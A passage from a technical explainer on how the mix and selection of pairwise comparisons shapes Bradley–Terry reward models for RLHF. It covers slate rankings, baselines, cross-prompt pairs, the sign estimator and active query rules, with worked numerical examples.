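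$$q = 0.6 + 0.1\,\frac{n_{AB}}{n_{AC}} = 0.9 - 0.1\,\frac{n_{AB}}{n_{BC}}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad n_{AB}\left(\frac{1}{n_{AC}}+\frac{1}{n_{BC}}\right) = 3.$$

If A–C and B–C are equally frequent, A and B tie when developers compare A with B 1.5 times as often as each other pair. Above that ratio, A leads by 0.18 when A–B is three times as frequent as each other pair and by 0.33 when it is ten times as frequent. The lead approaches 0.405 as the other comparisons become negligible. The threshold is the same for independent draws, where A and B tie when C makes up a quarter of the samples. If A and B split the remaining samples equally, A–B is 1.5 times as frequent as each other pair.

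In electrical terms, the sum in brackets is the resistance of the path from A to B through C, and $1/n_{AB}$ is the resistance of the direct path. A leads when the path through C has more than three times the resistance of the direct path. The threshold is three times because B does 30 points better than A against C, while A's majority over B is only 10 points above an even split.

Developers can reach the same tie without comparing A and B more often. If they start with equal counts and halve the comparisons of B with C, the detour's resistance rises to three times that of the direct line. A and B then have equal rewards, even though A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 57%. So when responses are compared with different mixes of alternatives, their win percentages do not determine how they rank by reward.

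### Common designs

**Rankings of a slate.** OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. Halpern and colleagues mention that developers often convert such rankings into pairwise labels. If the responses on a slate are independent draws from one model and the developers use every pair, each pair makes up the same share of the comparisons in the long run as it would if they drew two responses at a time, so the limiting reward is the same.

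Removing duplicates, a seemingly routine step, changes this and can reverse the order of two responses. Suppose a model produces A and B 45% of the time each and C 10% of the time. Independent draws put A ahead by 0.25. If the developers instead keep sampling until every slate contains each response exactly once, all three pairs become equally frequent and B leads by 0.15.

A slate also gives less information than its number of pairs suggests, because all the labels come from one person's ranking. For a ranking of $K$ responses in which every order is equally likely, the difference between two responses' wins has variance $K(K+1)/6$. If a different person labelled each pair, the variance would be $K/2$. For nine responses, the variances are 15 and 4.5, so the 36 comparisons from one ranking estimate a difference in rewards about as precisely as 11 independent comparisons.

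**One baseline.** Comparing every response with a single baseline gives a star, and the fit orders responses by their win rates against that baseline. The three two-pair designs above are stars, with B, A and C as the baseline in turn. One advantage over a complete graph is that adding a new response doesn't change the reward differences among the old ones. The order of two responses still depends on what people think of the baseline, so developers should choose one they can defend, such as the answer users get today. A reward fitted to comparisons with that answer shows which response most often improves on it, but may be a poor guide to which of two improvements people would choose.

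A weak baseline also makes the labels less informative. Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, estimating a response's score difference from the baseline with the same standard error takes 2.7 times as many comparisons when the response wins 90% of the time as when it wins 60%.

**Best against worst.** Another design has each person rank all the candidates, then keeps only the comparison between their best and worst. These comparisons are usually clear-cut, but they are a biased sample of opinion. In the running population, the 60% who rank A, B, C contribute a win for A over C, the 30% who rank B, C, A contribute a win for B over A, and the remaining 10% contribute a win for C over A. B therefore wins every kept comparison with A, although 60% of people prefer A, because those people rank C last and their preference for A over B never enters the data. Since B is undefeated, Ford's condition fails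 and B's score rises without limit. More data would not help, because the win rates in the dataset differ from those in the population.

Developers can avoid this bias by using an existing reward to select the best and worst responses and having new labellers compare them. The selection still affects how often each pair is compared. Suppose the developers draw three responses at a time, with A, B and C equally likely, and the existing reward ranks them B, A, C. The labellers then compare B with C twice as often as either of the other pairs. The existing reward already favours B, and this selection increases B's lead over A from 0.15 to 0.28.

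Independent draws have the clearest interpretation of these designs when the model is misspecified, because the fit gives the Borda order for a distribution that developers can state. However, most of the labels go to common responses. A developer who mainly wants to know whether A is better than B would do better to compare those two directly. This gives the smallest standard error for a given number of labels, and no third response can affect the answer. Direct comparison needs many more labels when dozens of pairs matter.

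### How much a poor choice of pairs can cost

Missing pairs matter especially when a population's majority preferences form a cycle. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) studies the kind of three-way cycle that appeared in the proof of Arrow's theorem. When the three groups are equally large, two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

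If the dataset contains only the pairs A–B and B–C, the fit puts A first, and a policy trained without a KL penalty always produces A. The fitted odds of A over C are $2 \times 2 = 4$, so the model predicts that 80% prefer A to C, when only a third do. Omitting A–B puts B first, and omitting B–C puts C first. (In Pásztor and colleagues' table, only a majority holds each preference, although their text says that all annotators prefer A to B and B to C.) If all three pairs appear equally often, the three responses tie, so even a slight shortage of one pair would decide which response the policy produces.

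*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that the choice of pairs can also lead to a policy that people like much less, whereas in the previous example an arbitrary choice arguably does little harm because no response deserves to win more than another. In their model, each person assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma\big(b\,(u(x)-u(y))\big)$. The larger $b$ is, the more consistently people choose the response they value more. They define distortion as the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the trained policy.

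Suppose first that developers draw both responses independently and the KL limit is loose enough not to restrict the policy. The distortion of RLHF is then at most

$$\left(\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}\right)^2,$$

whatever the population and however many responses there are. At $b=5$ this is 6.4. But if the choice of the second response can depend on the first, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit at any value of $b$.

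The proof builds a sequence of responses for three equally large groups of people. Everyone assigns the first response a utility of 1/3. Each new response reduces the utility of the group that liked the previous one most to zero, and raises the utility of each of the other two groups by slightly less than half of that loss. Average utility falls, but the new response still wins slightly more than half of its comparisons with the old one, because two groups gain and the third group's large loss has only a weak effect on the comparison. The developers then compare almost only neighbouring responses in the sequence. As in any chain, the fit adds up the log-odds between neighbours, so each response gets a higher reward than the one before, and the policy produces the last response, which has the lowest average utility.

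With $b=5$ and twelve responses, average utility falls from 0.33 for the first response to 0.15 for the twelfth. The fitted rewards imply that 70% of people prefer the twelfth to the first, but only 31% do in a direct comparison.

The loss grows slowly with the length of the chain. At $b=5$, a tenfold loss of average utility takes roughly 200 responses, each constructed to disappoint the group that liked the previous one most. The theorem rules out any general guarantee for a reward fitted to arbitrary pairs, but it doesn't show that large losses are common, because real candidates are unlikely to form such a sequence. Even under independent sampling, distortion can grow exponentially with $b$ when the KL limit restricts the policy.

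Gölz and colleagues are also concerned about Chatbot Arena, which shows new and highly ranked models more often and so doesn't draw its pairs independently. Their example suggests that any design that mostly compares neighbours, such as successive versions of a model, should also include some direct comparisons between responses far apart in the chain.

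## When one network scores the responses to many prompts

The designs so far gave each response its own score and compared a few responses to one prompt many times. In reward-model data, each response is typically compared with only one other, and both answer the same prompt. With 20,000 prompts, the comparison graph therefore has 20,000 separate pieces.

If each response's score were a free parameter, such data would be nearly useless. The single label on each pair would put the winner infinitely far above the loser and give no information about any third response. An accurate fit needs a connected graph of comparisons and many comparisons of each pair, and these data have neither. Free scores would also hide any misspecification, because the score difference within a pair can match any win rate for that pair.

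In practice, the network scores every response with the same parameters, so training it on a comparison of two cake recipes can change the reward it gives an answer about tax law.

### A reward that is linear in features

The last layer of a reward model usually multiplies a list of numbers, the response's features, by a list of weights and adds up the results. If the earlier layers stay fixed, the reward is

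$$r(x,y) = \theta \cdot \phi(x,y),$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ holds the features of response $y$ to prompt $x$ and $\theta$ holds the weights. Only the feature difference $\delta = \phi(x,y) - \phi(x,y')$ matters in a comparison, so the fit is a logistic regression on $\delta$. The balance equations now hold for each feature instead of each response:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,\sigma(\theta\cdot\delta)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,p(\delta)\big].$$

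Here $p(\delta)$ is the share of people who choose the first response when the difference is $\delta$, and the averages are over the pairs that the developers show them. The distribution of $\delta$ now plays the role of the counts $n_{ij}$. If no weights reproduce $p(\delta)$ for every difference, which errors stay small depends on this distribution.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) examines how training on one pair affects the rewards of unseen responses. If the reward is linear in fixed features, a training step on a pair whose features differ by $\delta$ (winner minus loser) changes the reward of another response, with features $\phi'$, in proportion to $\phi'\cdot\delta$. The topic of that response's prompt matters only if the features encode it.

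Features that describe only the prompt cancel in $\delta$, so comparisons within a prompt carry no information about their weights. The same is true of any quality in which the compared responses never differ. Developers often add a penalty on large weights to keep the estimate finite, but *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) cautions that a finite estimate doesn't show that the data are informative in every direction. For example, if no pair differs in tone, the penalty sets the weight on tone to zero, which a developer could mistake for evidence that people don't care about tone.

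### How pairs that differ in length change the weight on accuracy

Suppose a reward has one feature for accuracy (1 for a correct response, 0 for one with an error) and one for length (1 for long, 0 for short). Everyone gives accuracy a weight of 2. Half the people give length a weight of 3 and the other half give it −3. Each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

When a correct and an incorrect response have the same length, people choose the correct one $\sigma(2) = 88.1\%$ of the time. When the correct one is longer, those who like long responses choose it $\sigma(5) = 99.3\%$ of the time and the others $\sigma(-1) = 26.9\%$ of the time. The average is 63.1%, and it is the same when the correct response is shorter.

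Suppose also that the correct response is longer as often as it is shorter. By symmetry, the fit gives length a weight of zero. The equation for accuracy then sets $\sigma(\theta_{\text{accuracy}})$ equal to the overall share of choices that go to the correct response.

| Pairs that also differ in length | Choices for the correct response | Learned weight on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88.1% | 2.00 |
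| 20% | 83.1% | 1.59 |
| 50% | 75.6% | 1.13 |
| 80% | 68.1% | 0.76 |
| 100% | 63.1% | 0.54 |

Everyone gives accuracy a weight of 2, but the learned weight can be just over a quarter of that. This matters when the reward has to trade accuracy against something else. Suppose everyone also gives a friendly tone a weight of 1, and the developers measure this with separate pairs that differ only in tone, so the learned weight on tone is correct. Once more than about 60% of the accuracy pairs also differ in length, the reward is higher for a friendly response with an error than for a plain, correct response of the same length. Yet everyone values the correct response more, and it would win 73% of direct comparisons.

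The weight on length depends just as much on which pairs are compared. If the correct response is the longer one in every pair that differs in length, and the developers also include pairs of equal length, a weight of 2 on accuracy and −1.46 on length fits the two win rates exactly. If the correct response is always the shorter one instead, the weight on length becomes +1.46. In a population evenly split about length, training with $\beta = 0.1$ would therefore multiply or divide the odds of a long response against an equally accurate short one by about two million.

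### Whose preferences the fit counts most

When people have different weights, the learned weights are in one important case a weighted average of theirs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, prove this for feature differences that follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Write $u$ for one person's weights. The balance equation is then

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\delta\,\sigma(\theta\cdot\delta)\big] = \mathbb{E}_u\,\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\delta\,\sigma(u\cdot\delta)\big].$$

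Stein's lemma, a standard result about normal distributions, replaces the multiplication by $\delta$ with a derivative:

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\delta\,\sigma(u\cdot\delta)\big] = \Sigma\,u\;\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\sigma'(u\cdot\delta)\big].$$

Applying it to both sides and cancelling $\Sigma$ gives

$$\theta \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_u\big[\,w(u)\,u\,\big], \qquad w(u) = \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\sigma'(u\cdot\delta)\big].$$

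Since $\sigma' = \sigma(1-\sigma)$, the factor $w(u)$ is the variance of the person's answer, averaged over the pairs shown. Someone who is torn on most pairs has a variance near the maximum of 0.25, while someone who is nearly certain has a variance near zero and so has little influence. Each person's influence also depends on which pairs are shown, because the same person can be torn between similar responses and certain about very different ones.

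The size of the effect is easy to calculate for a population that Aouad and colleagues use as a counterexample. If we call the two features accuracy and length, half the people give them weights of 2 and −1, and the other half give them weights of 0 and 1. The average weights are 1 and 0, so the average person doesn't care about length. In the table, the spread of a feature is the standard deviation, across pairs, of the difference in that feature between the two responses.

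| Spread of accuracy | Spread of length | $w$ for weights (2, −1) | $w$ for weights (0, 1) | Learned weight on length, relative to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.141 | 0.207 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.099 | 0.115 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.063 | 0.207 | 1.14 |

In the bottom row, the pairs differ a lot in accuracy. People who care about accuracy then answer predictably and lose influence to those who look only at length, so length gets a larger weight than accuracy. A developer might choose such pairs specifically to learn about accuracy. The identity is exact only when the differences are normally distributed, but the balance equation behind it holds for any distribution of pairs.

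### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues want the reward to rank responses by average utility, where a person's utility for a response is the score that governs that person's choices. Their sign estimator changes only the loss function. It picks the reward that agrees with the most labels and counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, however large the reward difference.

The method assumes that people's departures from the average utility are symmetric, meaning they are as likely to go one way as the other. A majority then prefers whichever response has the higher average utility. If the reward model can express the average utility, that reward ranks every pair as the majority does. The fit doesn't have to misrank some pairs to rank others correctly, so how often each pair appears cannot affect the order of any two responses that the developers compare.

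In the running example, the majorities rank A above B, B above C, and A above C. The sign estimator would therefore put A first as long as all three pairs appear, regardless of how often each one does. If the majorities formed a cycle, the estimator would have to contradict at least one of them, and how often each pair appears would help determine which.

When symmetry fails, the option people choose more often can have the lower average utility. Aouad and colleagues give an example with two options, where 70% of the population slightly prefer the first (by 1) and 30% strongly prefer the second (by, say, 10). Average utility favours the second option by 2.3, but people choose the first 51% of the time, so a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the first higher. They use the example to criticize the usual fit, but the sign estimator would make the same mistake because it follows the majority.

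The estimator also has practical drawbacks. With linear utilities, it recovers the direction of the average weights but not their size, so developers must set the strength of the KL penalty separately. The estimator's error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data. Finding the exact optimum is computationally hard in general, and Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation that they sharpen during training.

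They tested it on 200 "digital twins", language-model personas built from real people's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one response to the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They then fitted a linear utility to each persona, treated the average utility as the truth, and generated labels from the fitted utilities. With 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the learned and true average weights was 63° for the usual fit and 41° for the sign estimator. The usual fit ordered 11.6% of pairs wrongly, and the sign estimator 8.2%. When they increased the variance of the personas' weights twelvefold, the error rates were 18.2% and 11.2%.

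These personas did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, which is encouraging, but 41° is still a large error. The test also used utilities of the same linear form as the reward and did not vary which pairs people saw.

Asking the same person more than once is an alternative to assuming symmetry. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) build on Gölz and colleagues' result that one comparison per person cannot in general identify average utility, however many people take part. Repeated answers show how strongly each person prefers one option to the other, and these strengths can be averaged across people. If the smallest gap in average utility becomes ten times smaller, the simplest method needs about a hundred times as many repeats per person. Better methods need only a fixed number of extra repeats for each tenfold reduction,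 and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this logarithmic growth.

The analysis treats a person's repeated answers as independent, which is doubtful if people remember what they chose. Repeats are also rare in existing data. An early Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and a user's votes may have been on different pairs.

### Why sparse comparisons can work

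Sun and colleagues explain the success of Bradley–Terry rewards on sparse data by treating the fit as a regression. The network learns a single function from embeddings (the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text) to rewards, rather than a separate score for each response, so every comparison in the data helps to estimate that function. They prove that if the true reward is a smooth function of the embedding and few win rates are close to 0 or 1, a suitable network recovers reward differences as the comparisons accumulate.

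The guarantee is weak in high dimensions. With $n$ comparisons, $d$ embedding dimensions, smoothness $b$ and a constant $\alpha$ that is larger when extreme win rates are rarer, the error bound shrinks roughly like

$$n^{-(1+\alpha)b/((1+\alpha)b+d)}.$$

For $b = 2$, $\alpha = 1$ and $d = 2{,}000$, ten times as much data reduces the bound by less than half a percent. If sparse comparisons work well in practice, the reward must have a simpler structure than the theorem requires. The theorem also assumes a single true reward, so it does not apply to disagreement between people.

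They also test a simpler model, which learns to predict whether a response won or lost without using its rival as input. In simulations, this classifier did better than Bradley–Terry when about 10% or more of the labels were wrong. It estimates the probability that a response wins against whatever rivals the developers show, so its scores still depend on the choice of rivals, but explicitly. Under independent sampling, this probability is the Borda score.

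### Comparing responses to different prompts

If one function scores every response, the mathematics doesn't require both responses in a comparison to answer the same prompt. Sun and colleagues argue that comparing responses to different prompts should give better labels, because people make fewer mistakes when two responses differ more in quality, and responses to different prompts differ more on average. In one of their calculations, annotators label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly, and doubling the spread in quality raises this to 77.8%.

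They tested the idea with six language models, two Anthropic datasets (one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness) and 40,000 labels per reward model. An existing reward model supplied the labels, with added noise, in place of annotators. They evaluated each new reward by using it to pick the best of 500 responses, then scoring that response with the existing model. Rewards trained on cross-prompt pairs did better than those trained on same-prompt pairs.

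Sun and colleagues also found that the gain from cross-prompt pairs depends on how varied the responses to each prompt are. They scored ten responses to each prompt and kept either the middle two or the best and worst. With the middle two, which were similar, same-prompt training often failed to produce a useful reward, and cross-prompt pairs helped substantially. With the best and worst, cross-prompt pairs helped little but did no evident harm. Randomly drawn pairs had reward differences close to those of the similar pairs, so the problem is probably common.

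The simulated annotator already has one scale for all prompts, however, whereas it isn't clear what a person should answer when asked whether a good lasagne recipe is better than a mediocre explanation of inheritance tax. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) similarly notes that cross-prompt comparisons make sense only if people judge all responses on a common scale, though it cites separate experimental support for them from Yin and colleagues in 2024. It adds that the reward might change so abruptly between prompts that learning the reward for one prompt helps little in predicting it for another.

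When people disagree, mixing prompts also changes what the reward measures. Suppose developers draw both responses at random from a pool that represents 10,000 prompts equally, and each response's score can be fitted independently. The rewards then follow the Borda order for the whole pool. Only one comparison in 10,000 involves two answers to the same prompt, so whether A ranks above B on their own prompt depends almost entirely on how each fares against answers to other prompts. The policy, however, only chooses among answers to the prompt it receives.

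### Whether a larger network removes the dependence

A larger network can remove errors that come from shared features. Suppose everyone agrees that medium-length answers are best, and the true reward is 1 for medium answers and 0 for short and long ones. If the learned reward is linear in length, short–medium pairs push the weight on length up and medium–long pairs push it down, so the mix of pairs decides its sign. A network that can represent a curve fits both kinds of pair, so the mix no longer changes the learned reward.

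Shared features can cause failures even when the developers compare every pair equally often. With free scores, this design always ranks one response above another if everybody prefers it. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and colleagues showing that linear rewards can violate this. A single set of weights is fitted to all pairs, so the directions that dominate the data may determine the weights and reverse the order of two responses that everybody ranks the same way.

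*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) extends the failure to polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and to networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width. For polynomials, two features and three voters are enough. The responses that cause the failure are constructed after the degree or width is fixed, so these results don't rule out that a large enough network could avoid the failure on any given set of responses.

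But extra capacity makes no difference in the earlier example, where people disagreed about length. Even a network that can represent any score for a response still gives that response the same score for everyone. If each of the four combinations of accuracy and length has its own score and both lengths are equally common, the balance equations have the same solution as before, so the gap between correct and incorrect responses still falls from 2 towards 0.54 as more pairs differ in length.

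In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, using votes as labels. Larger models did steadily better at spotting deliberately flawed responses, and improved on more of the tests with objectively correct answers. Performance on tests of subjective preference showed no clear trend with size. Disagreement would produce this pattern, but Wang and colleagues suggest instead that some subjective tests favour particular styles, while larger models become more neutral about style.

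The choice of data can also matter more than model size. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that its 1.7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on curated comparisons, beat a 70-billion-parameter model on five of seven benchmarks.

When comparisons are sparse, the more freely a network can adjust each response's score, the closer it comes to the case of separate pieces, in which one label pushes two scores apart without limit and gives no information about other responses. Early stopping, penalties and even the random seed then influence the reward differences that the comparisons don't determine.

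## Letting an algorithm choose the next comparison

Human labels are expensive, and a comparison whose answer is already predictable teaches the reward model little. Active query selection tries to avoid such comparisons by using the answers so far to choose the next pair. The developers fit a reward to the labels they have, score every pair they could ask about, collect labels for the highest-scoring pairs, and fit again. How often each pair is sampled then depends on the scoring rule and people's earlier answers, and the developers no longer set it directly.

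### Four kinds of rule

The simplest rule picks the pair whose predicted win rate $p$ is nearest to 50%, where $p(1-p)$ is largest and the answer is least predictable. If the current reward predicts 52%, 70% and 90% for three pairs, the developers ask about the 52% pair. But two nearly identical responses also have a predicted win rate of about 50%, and comparing them gives almost no information about any other response.

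Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, refine this rule for developers who mainly want to know which response in each pair is better. For each pair they compute a confidence interval for the reward difference and select the pair with the largest value of

$$\text{half-width of the interval} - |\text{estimated difference}|.$$

A pair with an estimated difference of 2 and a half-width of 1.5 scores −0.5, because the whole interval lies on one side of zero and the winner is already clear. A pair with a difference of 0.1 and a half-width of 0.4 scores 0.3, so the rule selects it even though its interval is narrower. Consider an idealized case with $d$ unrelated pairs, where one has a small difference $\varepsilon$ and the rest have a difference of 1. Always querying the pair with the widest interval needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels, while Zhao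 and Jun's rule needs about $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. For $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, these are 10,000 and 200 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms.

D-optimal design, which comes from classical statistics, looks for the comparison that adds most information about all the parameters together. For a reward that is linear in features, the information in a set of comparisons is the matrix

$$\mathcal{I} = \sum \hat p\,(1-\hat p)\,\delta\delta^{\top},$$

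where $\delta$ is the feature difference of a pair and $\hat p$ its predicted win rate. The larger the determinant of $\mathcal{I}$, the smaller the region of weights that the data leave plausible. Adding one comparison multiplies the determinant by $1+\hat p(1-\hat p)\,\delta^{\top}\mathcal{I}^{-1}\delta$. The last factor is the estimated variance of the pair's reward difference, so D-optimal selection favours pairs for which both the answer and the reward difference are uncertain. It avoids near-duplicates, because their $\delta$ is close to zero. *Reviving The Classics* applies the rule to the last layer of a neural reward model and retrains the whole network after each batch. In a two-dimensional simulation, the rule often compared many different points with a single anchor.

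A third approach trains several reward models and selects pairs on which they disagree. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) trains an ensemble of small networks on the same frozen language-model features. For each response, the ensemble's mean is the reward estimate and its standard deviation is the uncertainty. These give an optimistic and a pessimistic win rate for each pair, and a rule called InfoMax selects the pair with the largest gap between them.

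The remaining approach comes from dueling bandits, where a learner repeatedly picks two options and observes only which one wins. The aim is to find the best response, so the rule compares the current leader with a rival. Double Thompson sampling draws two plausible reward functions at random and compares the best response under one with the best response under the other. MaxMinLCB finds, for each response, the rival against which its pessimistic win rate is lowest. It then picks the response for which this lowest rate is highest and compares it with that rival.

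### Whether the rules save labels

*Reviving The Classics* tested eight selection methods on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, with responses from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. An existing reward model supplied the labels. At each step, each method chose 125 to 1,000 pairs from a pool of about 20,000, and the resulting reward was tested on how well it ranked 500 new responses to each test prompt. Over five random seeds, D-optimal selection needed the fewest labels and varied least from run to run. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining improved its results further, while the other methods showed no clear trend with batch size.

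Melikidze and colleagues ran a broader comparison. Thirty open-weight models answered each prompt in UltraFeedback, a rule picked two answers, and a language model judged them. The table shows improvements over the same 8-billion-parameter starting model, first for reward models on the benchmark RewardBench 2 and then for policies trained with DPO, averaged over four other benchmarks. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 on RewardBench 2 and 0.008 on the others as noise.

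| Rule | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| Ensemble disagreement (InfoMax) | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| Leader against rival (double Thompson sampling) | +0.224 | +0.023 |
| Leader against rival (MaxMinLCB) | +0.230 | +0.016 |
| Largest possible gap (DeltaUCB) | +0.339 | +0.120 |

Choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random for reward models, and both leader rules did clearly worse. The leader rules found good responses, as intended, but mostly compared them with each other, which gave the reward model little training in telling good responses from bad ones. DeltaUCB, Melikidze and colleagues' own method, selects the pair with the highest optimistic win rate, which is close to the opposite of choosing the most evenly matched pair. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DeltaUCB or a similar rule beat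 policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match the original dataset.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues found no such advantage. They trained policies of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO on responses from the current policy. Their active rule picks the prompts with the most varied responses, then the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. When GPT-5-mini judged the responses to harmlessness prompts, random selection gave higher average win rates over the starting policy for all three models tested (85.5% against 78.5%, 85.1% against 66.4%, and 68.5% against 65.1%). The active rule also took 20 times as long per cycle, 181 seconds against 9.

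The active rule did prevent some failures. With two weaker judges, some of the Gemma-2B runs that used random selection collapsed, and benchmark accuracy fell by 10 to 12 points on average over three seeds. Under active selection, it barely changed. That may make active selection worthwhile for a fragile model. But Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule, and their candidates all came from one policy. Melikidze and colleagues' pool came from thirty models of very different ability, so it contained far more pairs with a large gap in quality, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

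*PILAF* changes how the policy generates the two responses instead of choosing pairs from a fixed pool. Past answers still influence the comparisons, because the policy was trained on them. In the second round of training, with an existing reward model as the labeller and an 8-billion-parameter policy, *PILAF* reached an average reward of −9.80 at a KL divergence of 25.0 from the reference model, while ordinary sampling from the policy reached −10.16 at 35.2. *PILAF* matched the baselines' final reward with about 40% less training, though generating its pairs takes 1.5 times as much computation.

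A rule that relies on uncertainty also needs a good estimate of it. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared active and random selection using several methods of estimating a network's uncertainty. Active selection beat random selection with an ensemble and with two other methods. It did not beat random selection with dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the network, and it only matched random selection with the paper's own method.

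Developers should therefore include random pairs as a baseline in any trial of an active rule. The language-model experiments above do not test the effects of disagreement between people, since each run uses a single automated labeller. In Melikidze and colleagues' pipeline, for example, the judge scores each response separately and prefers the one with the higher score, so some assignment of rewards always ranks every pair as the judge does.

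### Why adaptive choice is harmless if the model is correct

It may seem that letting the answers choose the pairs must bias the fit. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the bias disappears as the data grow. Let $q_t$ be the pair in comparison $t$ and $y_t$ the answer. The probability of the whole record is

$$\prod_t P(q_t \mid \text{earlier pairs and answers}) \times P(y_t \mid q_t, r).$$

The first factor describes the selection rule. It depends on earlier answers, which the developers know, but not on the unknown scores $r$. This factor is therefore constant when they maximize the likelihood over $r$, and the rest of the likelihood is the same as for pairs fixed in advance.

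The balance equations show why the estimate converges to the true scores as well as keeping the same form. At the true scores, the difference between an answer (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the predicted probability of a win averages zero for every pair, even when earlier answers determined which pair came up. Over $n$ comparisons, the sum of these differences is of order $\sqrt n$, while the information about the scores grows in proportion to $n$, provided that the rule keeps comparing every part of the graph. The error in the estimated scores therefore shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

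The proviso is needed because a rule that stops comparing C leaves C's score with whatever error it had at the time. Each answer must also come from a newly drawn person. In the running example, 90% of people prefer B to C, but only 75% of those who prefer B to A also prefer B to C. An interface that asks about B and C only when the same person has just chosen B over A therefore measures a win rate of 75% instead of 90%.

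Consistency guarantees that an estimate approaches the true value as comparisons accumulate, but not that the usual error bars are valid after a finite number of them. Zhao and Jun point out that the confidence bound they rely on, like many similar ones, requires pairs to be chosen without reference to the answers.

If the model is misspecified, the fitted scores depend on how often each pair appears, and those frequencies now depend on the scores. In the limit, the scores must therefore solve the balance equations for the rule's long-run frequencies, and the rule must produce those same frequencies when applied to those scores. More than one set of scores may meet both conditions, and the early answers then determine which set the fit approaches.

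### Querying the pair nearest to even

Suppose developers first collect 100 comparisons of each pair from the running example's population, where 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 90% prefer B to C. Suppose also that the answers match these percentages exactly. The fitted reward for B is then 0.15 higher than the reward for A, so the model predicts that A beats B 46.4% of the time. Its predictions for the other two pairs are further from 50%, so the rule selects A–B.

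As the new answers arrive, the predicted win rate of A over B rises. It passes 50% after 50 more comparisons, when A–B has been compared 1.5 times as often as each other pair, and then approaches 60%. The predictions for the other two pairs approach 79% for A over C and 71% for B over C. A–B therefore stays the closest to even, so the algorithm chooses it every time, and A's lead over B in learned reward approaches 0.405. With the same people, comparing all three pairs equally often puts B first.

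C's score, meanwhile, rests on the original 200 comparisons with A and B, however many labels the developers buy.

The outcome also depends on where the developers start. Suppose they first compare A and B only with a baseline, C. The fit then implies that 86% of people prefer B to A. The pair closest to 50% is now A–C, at 60%. More comparisons of A with C only confirm the 60%, so the rule selects A–C forever. B's learned reward stays 1.79 above A's, and the developers never ask anyone to compare A with B, although most people prefer A to B.

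Bad luck in a small starting batch can do the same. With ten comparisons of each pair, B wins at least seven of its ten against A about 5% of the time, even though only 40% of people prefer B. If B wins exactly seven and the other two pairs match their true rates, the fit predicts that B beats A 75% of the time and A beats C 65% of the time, so the rule selects A–C. Further answers tend to bring the A–C prediction closer to 60%, and the unlucky result between A and B will probably go uncorrected.

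### Querying the leader against a random rival

Suppose the developers start from the same 100 comparisons of each pair, then always compare the current leader with one of the other two responses, chosen at random. B leads at first, so they compare B with A and B with C equally often. A and B tie when $n_{AB}(1/n_{AC}+1/n_{BC})=3$, by the condition derived earlier. This happens after 200 more comparisons, when A–B and B–C have 200 each and A–C still has 100.

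The lead then passes back and forth for a while, because comparing A with C more often initially helps B, but A eventually keeps it. Whichever of A and B leads, half of the new comparisons are between A and B and the other half involve C, so $n_{AC}+n_{BC}$ always equals $n_{AB}+100$. The product $n_{AC}\,n_{BC}$ is at most a quarter of the square of that sum, so B can lead only while $n_{AB}$ is below three-quarters of the sum, which means below 300. A therefore leads for good after at most 400 adaptive comparisons.

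From then on, the developers compare only A with B and A with C. This makes A the single baseline, so B and C eventually tie at 0.405 below A, although 90% of people prefer B to C. The few hundred early comparisons between B and C lose their influence slowly. B leads C by 1.17 after the starting batch and still leads by 0.07 after 20,000 comparisons.

This rule has an advantage for finding a single best response. A response can lead permanently only if a majority prefers it to each rival, so the rule can settle only on the Condorcet winner. If majorities form a cycle, no leader lasts. But training on the final reward does not push a policy to produce B more often than C, which matters if the KL penalty keeps the policy producing both.

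D-optimal selection has a milder effect here. In the numerical solution where frequencies and scores are consistent with each other, A–B gets 38% of the comparisons, A–C 32% and B–C 30%. This imbalance is too small to put A first.

| Rule | Long-run shares of A–B, A–C, B–C | $r_A-r_B$ | $r_B-r_C$ |
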